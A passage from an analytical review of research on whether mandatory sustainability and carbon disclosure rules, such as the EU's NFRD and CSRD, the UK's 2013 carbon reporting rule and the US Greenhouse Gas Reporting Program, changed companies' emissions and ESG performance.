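social: (74.4 − 58.1) − (58.9 − 44.7) = 16.3 − 14.2 = +2.1

EU companies' environmental and social scores both improved, but US companies' environmental scores improved more. After adjusting for size, finances and risk, de Villiers and colleagues estimated that the directive's effect was −6.3 points on the environmental score and +3.2 points on the social score, though the social effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero. They concluded that the directive had not improved companies' performance.

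The comparison on social matters depends on the units. EU companies gained more points than US companies but a smaller percentage, 28% against 32%, because they started from a higher score. Different starting scores also complicate the environmental comparison. US companies started at 32 out of 100 and EU companies at 58, so the US companies had many more easy improvements left to make. The two groups had similar earlier trends, which makes the comparison more credible but may not remove this advantage.

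The two teams' social results differ less than their conclusions do. The margin of error around the +3.2 estimate runs from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 8, and the 2.2 points that Cuomo and colleagues found are well within that range. The environmental results do conflict, because the margins of error around +2.0 and −6.3 do not overlap.

The results differ partly because they cover different periods. Between 2013 and 2018, the last year in Cuomo and colleagues' data, EU companies lost only 3.1 points relative to US companies on the unadjusted environmental averages. The rest of the 6.6-point loss came in 2019 and 2020, when US scores rose quickly. The choice of US companies also affects the results, because pairing companies by size and finances produces a different comparison group from taking every US company that the rater had covered since 2009.

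Researchers also disagree about how much British companies affect the results. These companies made up almost a third of Fiechter and colleagues' EU sample, and the United Kingdom passed other laws in the same years, including the Modern Slavery Act of 2015, that could have improved social scores. De Villiers and colleagues left British companies out. When they added these companies back, the social effect became significant, but only at the weak 10% level. They argue that the earlier finding therefore probably reflects British law. Their suspicion is reasonable, but Cuomo and colleagues report that their own baseline results stayed similar without British companies.

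Two master's theses, which are weaker evidence than the published articles, also reached different results. Baradulinaitė (2023), in *Does a widespread CSR reporting mandate provide sustained real effects?*, extended the study period to 2021 and found a lasting effect on disclosure but inconclusive evidence on CSR activities. Horstmann (2025) compared 708 matched EU and US companies and found that ESG scores rose after the directive's adoption.

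De Villiers and colleagues blame the directive's looseness, including its optional audits and weak sanctions. Fines in Italy ran from 20,000 to 150,000 euros, which is little for a large company, and the maximum in Bulgaria was about 1,500 euros. But the cross-country evidence doesn't support this explanation well. Cuomo and colleagues found that environmental and social scores did not rise significantly more in countries that required assurance or had stronger legal systems, although reporting increased more where legal systems were stronger. Better enforcement may therefore increase reporting without improving conduct. However, few countries required assurance, and most added no sanctions to those they already had for company reporting, so these comparisons are weak evidence of how a strict version of the NFRD would work.

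De Villiers and colleagues studied a directive that let companies leave out their energy use altogether, so they go too far when they suggest that disclosure mandates are unlikely to improve practice anywhere in the world.

### What an ESG rating measures

All of these estimates depend on commercial ratings, which can rise because a company publishes more. For example, a paper mill might have had an energy-saving policy since 2010 but not published it until its first compulsory report in 2018. The rater would then have evidence of the policy and raise the mill's score, even though the mill's electricity use had not changed.

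De Villiers and colleagues defend Refinitiv's scores as a measure of performance. Refinitiv collects more than 750 data points per company and also uses information from non-governmental organisations and the news. However, it describes the emissions component as covering a company's "commitment to" reducing emissions as well as its performance in doing so, which means a published promise can count towards the score.

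Among the US companies that Kim and colleagues studied, the correlation between publishing a CSR report and the environmental score was 0.76. Whether a company publishes a report therefore predicts more than half of the variation in environmental scores (0.76² ≈ 0.58). This doesn't prove that reports cause high scores, since companies that take the environment seriously may also be the ones that publish reports. But the correlation makes a two-point gain after a reporting law hard to interpret.

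This problem affects positive and negative findings differently. If the directive raised scores merely by making EU companies publish more, the gains that Cuomo and colleagues found overstate the real effects. It is then more striking that de Villiers and colleagues found no environmental gain, because EU companies should have gained a few points from disclosure alone. However, US companies were also publishing more in those years, which would have raised their scores in the same way.

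Refinitiv's scores are also relative, so a company's score depends partly on how others do. Refinitiv covered more and more companies over the period. If the added companies were mostly worse than those already covered, the existing ones would have moved up the ranking without changing what they did. That could explain some of the steady rise in both regions.

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) documented that raters often disagree about the same company. This disagreement can change a study's result. When de Villiers and colleagues repeated their analysis with scores from another rater, MSCI, the environmental effect was 0.016 on MSCI's scale and statistically indistinguishable from zero. That result is consistent with their conclusion that the directive brought no improvement, but it does not support their finding that EU companies had fallen behind.

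Fiechter and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by looking at other outcomes, including new CSR initiatives, improvements in companies' CSR infrastructure and firm performance. They found meaningful increases, which they believed went beyond attempts to make performance look better than it was. A new initiative is better evidence than a paragraph in a report, but it may still save very little energy. Cuomo and colleagues used a version of the Refinitiv score that deducts points for media scandals, and it rose by 4.5 points in their before-and-after model. This makes pure image-building less likely, but wasting electricity doesn't usually cause a scandal that would lead to a deduction.

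A 2020 study by Jackson and colleagues, summarised by Cuomo and colleagues, looked at disclosure rules in 24 OECD countries. Companies adopted significantly more CSR activities under such rules, but their level of irresponsible conduct did not fall.

### Emissions, waste and water

Measuring tonnes of emissions or waste avoids some of these difficulties. Ernst's *Corporate environmental performance under the NFRD* compared companies from the 27 current EU member states with US companies that operate only in the United States. It used data for 2010 to 2021 from the Trucost database, which covers greenhouse gas emissions, waste and water at more than 15,000 listed companies.

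Ernst doubted that the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends, so the main method estimates what each EU company would have emitted without the directive and allows common shocks to affect some companies more than others. An oil price rise, for example, can hit an airline harder than a bank. The regressions use logarithms, so a coefficient β converts into a percentage as follows:

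percentage effect = (e^β − 1) × 100

Total emissions fell by an estimated 22% (β = −0.2496), or by 17% in a more conventional difference-in-differences model. Ernst's range starts at 14%, but that figure comes from the coefficient for direct emissions only. Waste fell by between 11% and 21%, depending on the method. Evidence of a fall in water use was weak.

| Study | Data end in | Measure | Environmental effect | Social effect |
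|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiechter and colleagues | 2018 | Refinitiv ratings and other indicators | No clear gain | Gain |
| Cuomo and colleagues | 2018 | Refinitiv ratings | +2.0 points | +2.2 points |
| de Villiers and colleagues | 2020 | Refinitiv ratings | −6.3 points | +3.2 points, not significant |
| Ernst | 2021 | Tonnes of emissions | −17% to −22% | Not studied |

Ratings and emissions evidently give different results, and one can't easily be converted into the other because a rating also covers policies and products. US companies could have improved their policies quickly while EU companies cut their emissions, in which case both environmental results for the later years would be right.

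The effect on emissions also varies widely between industries. The table shows Ernst's estimates for each sector, converted to percentages. "Not significant" means the estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero effect.

| Sector | Average emissions per company, million tonnes a year | Estimated effect on total emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Health care | 0.8 | −25% |
| Financials | 0.4 | −22% |
| Industrials | 1.9 | −16% (weak evidence) |
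| Information technology | 0.5 | −19%, not significant |
| Utilities | 8.0 | −14%, not significant |
| Materials | 13.9 | −11%, not significant |
| Energy | 13.6 | −8%, not significant |

The clear reductions are in sectors that emit little. A 22% cut by the average financial company would eliminate about 78,000 tonnes of emissions a year, while a 1% cut by the average materials company, such as a steel or cement maker, would eliminate about 139,000 tonnes. Ernst suggests that banks and health care companies are more sensitive to investors and consumers, and that heavy industry can't reduce emissions without expensive new equipment.

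The directive may have affected heavy industry. The estimates for utilities, materials and energy are all negative, but splitting the sample by sector leaves fewer companies in each group, which makes a moderate effect hard to detect. In materials, emissions from purchased energy fell by about 35%, a statistically significant result. This is the study's most direct sign that companies used less energy or bought cleaner energy, though the data don't show which.

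The reductions in finance and health care may not reflect changes in conduct, because they come mainly from supply-chain emissions. Neither sector had a significant fall in direct emissions or in emissions from purchased energy. A bank's supply-chain emissions can fall because its suppliers' electricity gets cleaner, even if the bank and its suppliers do nothing differently.

Trucost's figures also depend partly on reporting. When a company publishes no figure, Trucost uses a model to estimate one, and estimated and published figures tend to differ in level. The NFRD led more EU companies to publish, so published figures replaced some of the estimates during the period, and that switch alone could look like a change in emissions. Ernst controlled for the source of each figure, which should remove the average difference but may not remove differences that vary between companies.

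Ernst applied the same analysis to 2,017 Japanese and Swiss companies outside the directive's reach and found that their emissions also fell significantly. Because these companies were already on a different path before 2016, Ernst attributes the fall to domestic policies and rules out a general international trend. That conclusion is too strong, since a test with mismatched earlier trends can't settle the matter either way. Companies in many rich countries may still have been cutting emissions faster than purely domestic US ones, regardless of the directive.

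### American companies with European subsidiaries

The NFRD may also have changed companies it did not directly cover. For example, managers at a US manufacturer with a factory in Germany can see what their German competitors publish and how investors, journalists and campaigners respond, and they may decide to match those competitors.

Kim and colleagues compared US companies that had at least one EU subsidiary with US companies that had none, in the three years before and after the first compulsory reports appeared in 2018. They scored reporting by giving one point for each of five features, such as a separate CSR report, coverage of global operations or an outside check. This score rose by 0.26 points more among companies with EU subsidiaries, which had started from an average of 1.0, than among those without. Their conduct, measured by a combined environmental and social score, improved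 by 2.5 points more.

The effect was stronger for companies with a larger presence in Europe. Those with ten or more EU subsidiaries gained a further 3.6 points on their environmental scores. Companies with subsidiaries only in other foreign countries showed no significant effect, so being a multinational does not seem to explain the result. The researchers also excluded companies with shares listed in the EU and still found an improvement.

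Unlike in the EU, the effect was stronger among US companies that already had good CSR records. This may be because a legal duty reaches companies that would rather not report, while a company that voluntarily copies foreign competitors probably already cares about the subject or has staff who work on it.

Ernst found a similar spillover in emissions. About 376 US companies with EU subsidiaries cut their emissions by 19% and their water use by 13% relative to purely domestic companies, with no clear effect on waste. Ernst interprets this as the "Brussels effect", the tendency of EU rules to influence companies elsewhere that want to sell in Europe.

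But 19% is surprisingly close to the 22% that Ernst estimated for companies directly under the directive, also compared with purely domestic US companies. Together, the estimates suggest that EU companies cut their emissions by only about 4% more than US multinationals. Either the directive influenced US multinationals almost as much as the companies it bound, or large international companies on both continents were reducing emissions for other reasons. The second explanation seems at least as likely.

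Because of such spillovers, studies that use US companies as an unaffected comparison group may understate the directive's effect in the EU. Kim and colleagues estimate that spillovers raised the scores of companies with EU subsidiaries by an average of 2.7 points on the environment and 2.4 points on social measures. If every US company in the study by de Villiers and colleagues had gained that much, correcting for it would reduce the amount by which EU companies fell behind on the environment from 6.3 points to 3.6, and raise the social effect from 3.2 points to 5.6. Spillovers could therefore hide a social improvement, but they probably can't explain the whole environmental result.

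### Staying below the size threshold

A company can also respond to a reporting duty by avoiding it. Under Omnibus I, a company with 1,005 employees and a turnover of 600 million euros has to report, but it would no longer have to if it moved five jobs to a contractor. Its incentive to do this depends on how much reporting costs and how close it is to the limit.

Under French labour law, for example, several duties on social dialogue, profit-sharing and accounting begin at 50 employees. *Do firms under-report their workforce as having 49 employees*, a report from the French research institute IPP, found that a significant proportion of companies deliberately declared fewer employees than they had to stay below the threshold. Compliance seemed to depend on the declared number of employees rather than the real one, and enforcement was too weak to catch the difference.

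This is only an analogy. The NFRD's limit of 500 employees applied to listed companies, banks and insurers, which have audited accounts and would find it harder to misstate the size of their workforce. A company could not avoid the duty by splitting into subsidiaries, because the limit applied to the whole group. Companies content to write a few pages could also meet the duty at little cost. The CSRD requires much more, so companies have more to gain by staying small.

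Researchers can look for avoidance by counting companies at each size. If there are about 40 companies in each ten-employee band between 900 and 990, but 70 in the band just below the limit and 15 in the band just above it, some companies have probably adjusted their numbers. Researchers would need payroll or social security records to find out whether those companies really employ fewer people or only say so.

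Avoidance can also bias estimates of real effects. Comparing companies just above and just below a limit works only if they are otherwise alike. If many of the companies just below deliberately avoided reporting, those companies may also be the least interested in saving energy. The companies that report would then look better even if reporting changed nothing.

### The CSRD and the companies it released

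The CSRD removed several of the features that researchers blame for the NFRD's weak results. Ernst suggests that the CSRD's common standards and climate transition plans could give heavy polluters a stronger incentive to change, but this is a prediction, because the study's data end in 2021, before the directive became law. Even if companies changed their conduct in 2024, the first year they reported on, one or two years of figures give little basis for separating the law's effect from ordinary changes in output and energy prices.

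If companies acted in advance of the CSRD, as they did with the NFRD, a study of the CSRD should start its comparison well before 2024. The second wave of companies could show the effect of early action alone, because many of them prepared for a duty that the EU then postponed or withdrew. Any lasting improvement at these companies would have to come from the preparation, since no compulsory report followed.

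The first-wave companies that Omnibus I released allow a different test. Take two groups of companies with about 700 employees each that reported for 2024. One group is in countries that used the option to exempt them for 2025, and the other is in countries that kept the duty until the end of 2026. Suppose that electricity use falls from 100 to 99 in the released group and from 100 to 97 in the group that still reports. Then

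effect of release = (99 − 100) − (97 − 100) = −1 − (−3) = +2

and release would have raised electricity use by 2 points compared with continued reporting.

Such a result would also help show how reporting works. If companies changed because outsiders were reading their figures, their conduct should slip once they stop publishing, but if they changed because they had installed meters and found waste, most of the savings should remain. If conduct stays the same after companies stop reporting, however, it could also mean that reporting never had any effect. To tell these last two explanations apart, researchers would have to know whether the same companies improved when they first began to report.

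No full result is possible yet, because most of the departing companies must still report for 2026. Their first year without a reporting duty is 2027, and figures for that year will not appear until 2028. Countries that exempted companies early can be studied sooner, but governments that were quick to use the exemption may differ from the rest in other ways, such as their energy policies.

The largest practical problem is that companies released from reporting may stop publishing the figures researchers need. Those that continue voluntarily will probably be the ones with the best results. Databases such as Trucost can fill the gaps with estimates, but an estimate based on a company's industry and size would not reveal that the company had stopped trying to save energy. Researchers will need sources that do not depend on company reports, such as electricity suppliers' meter readings or the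 verified emissions figures that power stations and factories must submit under the EU's carbon market. However, meter readings are often confidential, and the carbon market covers few of the offices, shops and smaller factories that the released companies operate.

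## What happened when companies had to publish carbon and energy figures

Researchers mostly had to judge the NFRD's effects from ESG ratings. Rules that require companies to publish one physical quantity are easier to study, because a tonne of carbon dioxide is the same in every report. The best-studied examples are a 2013 UK rule for listed companies and a US programme for large industrial sites that began in 2010, neither of which requires emissions cuts.

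Most studies of these two rules find that emissions, or emissions per unit of output, fell by 7% to 16% more where the rule applied than where it didn't. Their findings differ on how long the cuts lasted, and some of the emissions may have moved to places the rules don't cover. Both rules concern carbon rather than energy, and a company can cut its emissions without using less energy.

### The UK's carbon reporting rule of 2013

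From October 2013, UK companies listed on the London Stock Exchange's main market or certain foreign exchanges had to publish their Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions in their annual reports, along with a ratio of emissions to some measure of activity, such as sales. *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019) emphasises that these requirements were much more specific than the NFRD's.

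The rule immediately made companies' emissions easier to compare. Jouvenot and Krueger give the example of Unilever and Tesco. For 2012, one reported its total reduction since 2008 and the other listed yearly percentage reductions, so an investor couldn't tell which company emitted more. A year later, both published emissions totals and ratios. By the end of 2016, about 98% of the companies under the rule reported their emissions, compared with 40% of listed companies elsewhere in Europe.

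The most careful estimate of how emissions changed comes from *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021), which compares 24 UK companies with 104 listed companies from other EU countries between 2009 and 2018. Its data come from the EU's carbon market, where outside verifiers check each site's emissions, so the figures don't depend on what companies chose to put in their annual reports.

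The site figures were already public before 2013, but anyone who wanted a company's total had to find each site and trace its owner. The rule made this existing information easier to find. Even so, UK companies cut their direct emissions by about 8% relative to the others. Emissions also fell by about 13% per unit of production costs and about 10% per unit of sales, so lower output doesn't explain the cut.

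The estimated cut in emissions depends on how the researchers treat sites that closed. An earlier working paper by Downar and colleagues put the cut at 14% to 18%. The published estimate of 8% leaves out sites that shut down, even temporarily. Including temporary closures raises it to 17% to 19%, and including permanent ones raises it to 24% to 26%. The 8% estimate is the most believable, because few companies would close a site such as a steel mill just to report lower emissions.

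UK companies' emissions dropped as soon as the rule took effect, but the gap between them and companies elsewhere in the EU closed after about two years. UK companies may have brought forward improvements they would have made anyway, such as replacing an old boiler. The other companies may also have caught up as they prepared for the NFRD, which was already law by then.

Downar and colleagues conclude that the rule didn't hurt companies' finances, but their evidence is weaker here. Before adjustment, UK companies' gross margins (the share of sales left after production costs) fell by 3 percentage points relative to the comparison group. After adjustment for size, debt and similar factors, the fall was 1.5 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 1, so the emissions cuts could have been free or fairly expensive.

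Jouvenot and Krueger used self-reported emissions figures from a larger sample of 163 UK companies and 356 from elsewhere in Europe. They estimated that total emissions fell by 14.8%, which they revised to about 16% in the 2021 version of their paper. They included only companies that already published emissions in 2010. This stops new reporters from distorting the averages, but it means the study shows nothing about the companies that most wanted to avoid reporting.

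The earlier draft breaks the result down by type of emissions. Direct emissions fell by 7.7%, close to what Downar and colleagues estimated from quite different data. Emissions from purchased energy fell by 18.9%. Supply-chain emissions, which the rule didn't require companies to report, did not change significantly.

The largest emitters cut the most. Among the third of companies with the highest emissions, UK companies' emissions fell by about 19% relative to those of their European counterparts, while the lowest-emitting third made no cut. Ernst found roughly the opposite pattern across sectors under the NFRD. This may be because the UK rule, unlike the NFRD, required heavy emitters to publish the figure that made them look worst.

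The two teams seem to disagree about cost. Jouvenot and Krueger, in their 2021 revision, attribute the cuts to costly operational changes, whereas Downar and colleagues found no significant rise in production costs or investment. Both could be right if the changes were costly but small relative to a large manufacturer's total spending.

### The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program

The US programme collects figures by site instead of by company. Most sites that emit at least 25,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases a year, roughly the emissions from the energy use of 2,200 homes, must report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which publishes the figures online. Many must give separate figures for individual boilers and furnaces. In 2010 the programme covered more than 6,200 sites, which produced about half of all US emissions.

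Sites began measuring their emissions in 2010, but the EPA did not publish the figures until January 2012. In *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, Tomar (2023) used this gap to compare emissions in the two years before publication with the two years after. The comparison group was Canadian sites, which had been publishing their emissions since 2004. The study left out power plants, which already had to report their emissions in detail.

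After publication, US sites' emissions fell by 7.9% relative to those of Canadian sites in the same industry. The result holds when the data run to 2016, so there is less sign of fading than in the UK. US companies' investment rose by 2.5% of their assets relative to Canadian companies, which suggests they bought new equipment. Their margins didn't change significantly.

The main doubt is whether Canadian sites are a good comparison. They make up only a tenth of the sample, and many industries have no Canadian sites. US shale gas was also becoming plentiful in these years, and burning gas emits less carbon than burning oil or coal. Tomar adjusted for regional gas prices, which should remove much of this effect, but prices may not fully reflect how easily a site could get a gas connection.

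Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, studied the power plants that Tomar left out. These plants had long reported their emissions to the government, and the public could get the data with some effort. The researchers could therefore compare about 2,000 US plants from 2004 to 2018, including some too small for the programme to cover.

Covered plants cut their carbon dioxide emissions per megawatt-hour of electricity by about 7% relative to exempt plants, or about 130 pounds for the average covered plant. Other versions of the analysis give cuts of just under 4% to just over 10%. The lowest estimates come from calculating emissions from the fuel that plants burned instead of using the emissions they reported. Plants owned by listed companies made a larger cut of about 10%.

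Cheap gas is a problem here too, because large coal plants had the most to gain from switching. Yang and colleagues' main analysis compares all covered plants with all exempt ones, and these differ greatly in size. They reply that the 25,000-tonne limit is arbitrary, so a coal plant just above it should have no more reason to switch than one just below, but this is a good argument only for a comparison of plants close to the limit.

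Not every such rule has had an effect. A 2013 study by Matisoff, which Yang and colleagues cite, found that state-level reporting requirements in the US did not change power plants' emissions. State programmes often published their data late and rarely required annual reports, which may explain the difference.

### How a plant learns from its competitors' figures

Disclosure rules may change what a company does by letting it compare its figures with its competitors'. Suppose a cement plant emits 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide from fuel for each tonne of cement. Its manager may think this is normal until a similar plant in the same state turns out to emit 0.7. The manager then knows that lower emissions are possible, and the boiler-by-boiler data may suggest where to look for reductions. This kind of comparison, called benchmarking, can work even if no investor or journalist reads the figures.

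Tomar tested in several ways whether plants learn from each other. If they do, their emissions should become more alike, and after publication the spread of emissions within US industries shrank by 20% to 31%, depending on the measure. Jouvenot and Krueger also found that emissions within UK industries became more alike after the 2013 rule.

But plants can become more alike for other reasons. A very inefficient plant has plenty of room to improve, and an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a more normal one. The most persuasive test uses the delay in publication to account for these effects.

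For this test, Tomar needed to know how much carbon each plant emitted per unit of output, although few plants publish their output. The solution was to use another pollutant as a stand-in. A paper mill, for example, releases certain chemical vapours when it turns wood chips into pulp, and the amount depends on how much pulp it makes rather than on how efficiently it burns fuel. The measure is therefore

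carbon intensity ≈ carbon dioxide emissions ÷ emissions of a pollutant that rises with output

In 2012, managers could see their competitors' figures for 2010 but not yet those for 2011. Plants that looked worse than their local competitors on the 2010 figures made larger cuts in 2012. How plants compared on the 2011 figures didn't predict their cuts. If plants had just been drifting back towards the average, the 2011 figures should have predicted the cuts better than the 2010 figures.

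Other evidence also suggests that companies learned from their competitors. Companies that regularly looked up competitors' financial reports cut emissions at their sites by about 7 percentage points more than other companies did. Cuts were also largest where competing plants had started with very different production processes and so had more to learn from each other. Over the next few years, plants' processes became about 6% more similar to those of their low-carbon competitors and about 3% less similar to those of their high-carbon ones.

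These additional results are less certain because companies that study their competitors may be better managed in general, and there were no Canadian data for checking the changes in processes. Still, it is hard to think of another explanation that fits all of these results and the timing test.

Benchmarking depends on detailed data, which companies often don't want to publish. When the EPA proposed the programme, it received 766 letters about the rules for burning fuel. Most came from manufacturers who considered the requirements excessive and wanted to report only site-wide figures, partly to protect confidential information. But a competitor could learn very little from a single total for a site that makes several products.

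Tomar also looked at the two years when sites measured their emissions but reported them only to the EPA, and found no significant cut. In one of the more precise estimates, the margin of error runs from a fall of 3.1% to a rise of 11%. The same analysis found a cut of 11.2% once the figures became public, so a cut that large in the earlier period is unlikely.

This is the best evidence available on reporting to a regulator alone, but it relies on estimated emissions. Sites had no official carbon figures for 2008 and 2009, so Tomar estimated them from carbon monoxide, which burning fuel also gives off. In a check against known figures, the method explained only 42% of the variation between sites. Two years may also be too short for a company to act on what it learns from its own meters.

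Sites didn't act early, even though they had known since 2009 that the EPA would publish their figures. Large companies in the EU, by contrast, began to change before their first compulsory reports under the NFRD. One possible explanation is that American plant managers couldn't compare their plants with others until the figures were published.

### Total emissions and emissions per unit

A company's total emissions are its output multiplied by its emissions per unit of output:

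total emissions = output × emissions per unit

If a cement works makes 1 million tonnes of cement and emits 0.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of cement, it emits 800,000 tonnes in total. If it then cuts its emissions per tonne by 10%, to 0.72 tonnes, but raises output by 20%, its total emissions rise by 8%, to 864,000 tonnes (1.2 million × 0.72).

Emissions per unit show whether managers are running the plant well, but the effect on the climate depends on the total. A growing company will usually prefer to talk about the ratio, and a shrinking one about the total, which is a good reason for the UK rule to require both.

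In the UK, both total emissions and emissions per unit fell. In Tomar's study, total emissions fell by 7.9% and emissions per unit by about 7%, although the second result is no longer statistically significant after all the adjustments. Yang and colleagues' main results are for emissions per megawatt-hour, so they don't show whether the plants' total emissions fell.

Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues (2022) found in *Under Pressure?* that the two measures moved in opposite directions. They studied 1,454 US companies from 2007 to 2016, about 260 of which owned sites covered by the US programme. They used each company's direct emissions worldwide, including those from sites the programme doesn't cover.

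Covered companies improved their emissions per dollar of assets by 18.5% more than other companies did. But their total emissions fell by less. Uncovered companies' emissions fell by 43.3%, and Bauckloh and colleagues give a fall of 14.6% for covered companies. They get this second figure by adding two percentages that have different bases. Combining their coefficients properly gives

(e^(−0.567 + 0.252) − 1) × 100 ≈ −27%

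The correction only partly closes the gap. Taken at face value, the study suggests that the programme made companies more efficient without reducing their contribution to climate change.

Both parts of that conclusion are doubtful. The comparison group consists largely of technology, health care and service companies, which have little in common with oil producers and power companies. A 43% fall in emissions at the average uncovered company is also implausibly large. The average company appears in the data for only five or six of the ten years, so if smaller companies joined the database later, average emissions would have dropped even if no company cut anything. The researchers adjusted for company size, but they didn't compare each company with its own starting point, as Tomar did with sites.

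The improvement in emissions per dollar depends on the units. Uncovered companies improved by 0.017 tonnes per thousand dollars of assets and covered companies by 0.096, which looks like a big difference. But covered companies emit far more to begin with. As a share of each group's average over the whole period, the improvements are

uncovered: 0.017 ÷ 0.070 ≈ 24%

covered: 0.096 ÷ 0.361 ≈ 27%

The two groups improved by almost the same percentage. The study shows the risk of relying on a ratio alone, but it is weak evidence for or against an effect of the programme.

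### What carbon figures show about energy use

A fall in carbon emissions doesn't necessarily mean that a company used less energy. The clearest example is purchased electricity:

Scope 2 emissions = electricity bought × emissions per unit of electricity

If a supermarket chain buys the same amount of electricity every year while the grid becomes 20% cleaner, its annual report will show a 20% fall in Scope 2 emissions, even though the chain has done nothing to reduce them.

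The largest cut that Jouvenot and Krueger found in UK companies' emissions was 18.9%, in Scope 2, but this is poor evidence that the companies saved electricity. In 2013, the same year as the reporting rule, the UK government introduced an extra charge on power producers' carbon emissions, while power companies in most of the comparison countries paid only the EU's carbon price. Downar and colleagues left Scope 2 out of their study because a fall in UK companies' Scope 2 emissions could come entirely from changes at power stations.

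Direct emissions are closer to a measure of energy use, since they come mostly from burning fuel, but companies can also cut them by changing fuels. For the same amount of heat, coal gives off 228.6 pounds of carbon dioxide and natural gas 117, so a plant that switches from coal to gas can roughly halve its emissions without saving any energy. Yang and colleagues found that the odds of changing main fuel were 55% higher for covered power plants than for exempt ones, and that plants burning coal or oil were more likely to switch. At least some of the 7% cut in their study probably came from cleaner fuel.

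Some companies had cheap ways to save energy. Tomar cites a boiler at an arsenal in New York State, where engineers fitted new sensors and controls in three days and cut carbon dioxide emissions by 4%. A manager who learns that a competitor's boilers do better might well try something similar. None of the studies shows how much of the total cut came from savings like this and how much from changing fuels.

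A company can improve its carbon figure by changing fuel or waiting for the grid to become cleaner. If it had to publish its energy use, it could improve that figure only by becoming more efficient, producing less or moving the work elsewhere. An energy reporting rule could therefore have a smaller effect on energy use than the 7% to 16% that researchers found for carbon.

### Did the emissions move elsewhere?

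A cut in emissions at one plant does little good if an increase at another offsets it. The strongest evidence that this happened comes from companies that owned both covered and exempt power plants in the US. According to Yang and colleagues, these companies reduced emissions per megawatt-hour at their covered plants, but the rate rose by 25% to 56% at their exempt ones.

Those percentages are alarming, but the exempt plants are small. The average plant in the study generated about 1.3 million megawatt-hours a year, so a cut of 130 pounds per megawatt-hour would save about 78,000 tonnes. An exempt plant can't add more than 25,000 tonnes, because it would then have to start reporting. The average company for which the researchers had financial data owned about four covered plants and 1.4 exempt ones, which gives

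saved at covered plants: 4 × 78,000 = 312,000 tonnes

most that exempt plants could add: 1.4 × 25,000 = 35,000 tonnes

By this rough calculation, shifting emissions to exempt plants could have cancelled at most about 11% of the savings. The rise may not be deliberate, since a small backup plant that runs less often, and starts and stops more, can burn more fuel per unit of electricity. But the result suggests that companies treat published figures differently from unpublished ones, and a rule with a higher limit would leave them more room to shift emissions.

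Moving production abroad seems to have been less of a problem. Tomar compared industries by how easily they can relocate and found that the cuts were concentrated in those that can't, such as cement and mining, whose products are heavy or whose raw materials are fixed in place. If companies had been moving emissions abroad, the cuts should have been largest in the industries that can relocate easily.

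The UK evidence is less complete because Downar and colleagues could see companies' sites across the EU and Norway but not elsewhere, so they can't rule out that some production moved to somewhere such as Asia. The worldwide figures that Bauckloh and colleagues used could in principle reveal such a shift. About 80% of covered companies' direct emissions came from sites in the US programme. Emissions from their other sites would have had to rise by about 32% to cancel a 7.9% cut at the sites in the programme. The study doesn't compare the two kinds of site directly, so it can't show whether that happened.

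A company can also lower its own total emissions by selling a polluting plant, even if the plant emits as much as before under its new owner. This can't explain the main UK estimate of 8%, because Downar and colleagues excluded every site that changed owners. Tomar measured emissions at each site, which a sale alone would not change. But Jouvenot and Krueger used company totals, so sales could account for part of their larger estimate.

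Outsourcing is harder to check. A manufacturer might close its own foundry and buy castings from a supplier, which would turn direct (Scope 1) emissions into supply-chain (Scope 3) emissions. If this were common, Scope 3 should rise as Scope 1 falls. Jouvenot and Krueger found no significant change in Scope 3 in the UK. Tan, Luo and Su, in *Mandatory GHG Disclosure and Corporate Emissions*, compared reporting rules across countries and found that Scope 3 emissions fell along with the others, which they interpret as genuine improvement.

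Scope 3 figures are too unreliable to settle the question, since companies often estimate them and keep adding categories. *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains* cites an estimate that Scope 3 emissions are on average 11.4 times as large as Scope 1 and Scope 2 combined. At that ratio, a company that moved 8% of its Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions to suppliers would raise its Scope 3 figure by only 0.7%, which is too little to distinguish from the errors.

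The table sets out the five main studies. Each effect is relative to the study's comparison group.

| Study | Rule | Outcome | Effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downar and colleagues | UK, 2013 | Direct emissions at European sites | −8%, fading after about two years | Only 24 UK companies, and no data on sites outside Europe |
| Jouvenot and Krueger | UK, 2013 | Company-wide emissions | −15% to −16% | The grid became cleaner, and companies may have sold plants |
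| Tomar | US, figures public from 2012 | Total emissions per site | −7.9% | Few Canadian sites to compare with |
| Yang and colleagues | US, 2010 | Power plants' emissions per megawatt-hour | −7% at covered plants, but +25% to +56% at the same owners' exempt plants | Cheap gas favoured large coal plants |
| Bauckloh and colleagues | US, 2010 | Companies' direct emissions worldwide | −18.5% per dollar of assets, but a smaller fall in total emissions | Very different companies in the comparison group |

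## Who puts pressure on companies that disclose

Most disclosure laws rely on pressure from outsiders, such as investors who might sell their shares, campaigners who might protest and customers who might complain. Managers can also learn from competitors' carbon figures, even if nobody outside the industry reads them. Companies have improved their conduct under several laws that rely on outsiders, but researchers have rarely shown that outside pressure was the cause. The evidence is strongest for local newspapers and campaigners and weakest for customers.

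### Investors

Share prices give an idea of what investors expected from the NFRD before any company had reported under it. Grewal, Riedl and Serafeim (2019), in *Market Reaction to Mandatory Nonfinancial Disclosure*, studied three dates on which the directive became more likely: the Commission's proposal in April 2013, the agreement between the Parliament and the Council in February 2014, and the Parliament's vote in April 2014. They paired each covered company with a similar uncovered one in the same country and sector, and added up each company's share returns over the five trading days around each date.

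The 2015 working paper by Grewal and colleagues gives the averages for 2,053 pairs:

covered − uncovered = −2.50% − (−1.71%) = −0.79%

Investors expected the directive to cost shareholders money on average. Companies with weak environmental, social and governance records and little disclosure lost 1.54%, while those with strong records and fuller disclosure gained 0.52%.

The cost of writing the reports is too small to explain the loss. The Commission estimated it at between 33,000 and 604,000 euros a year. For a company worth 10 billion euros, a fall of 0.79% is 79 million euros. Even the highest reporting cost, paid every year forever and discounted at 5%, has a present value of only about 12 million euros (604,000 ÷ 0.05). Grewal and colleagues suggest that investors also expected the reports to reveal bad news, help competitors, and put pressure on companies to spend money on problems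 such as pollution.

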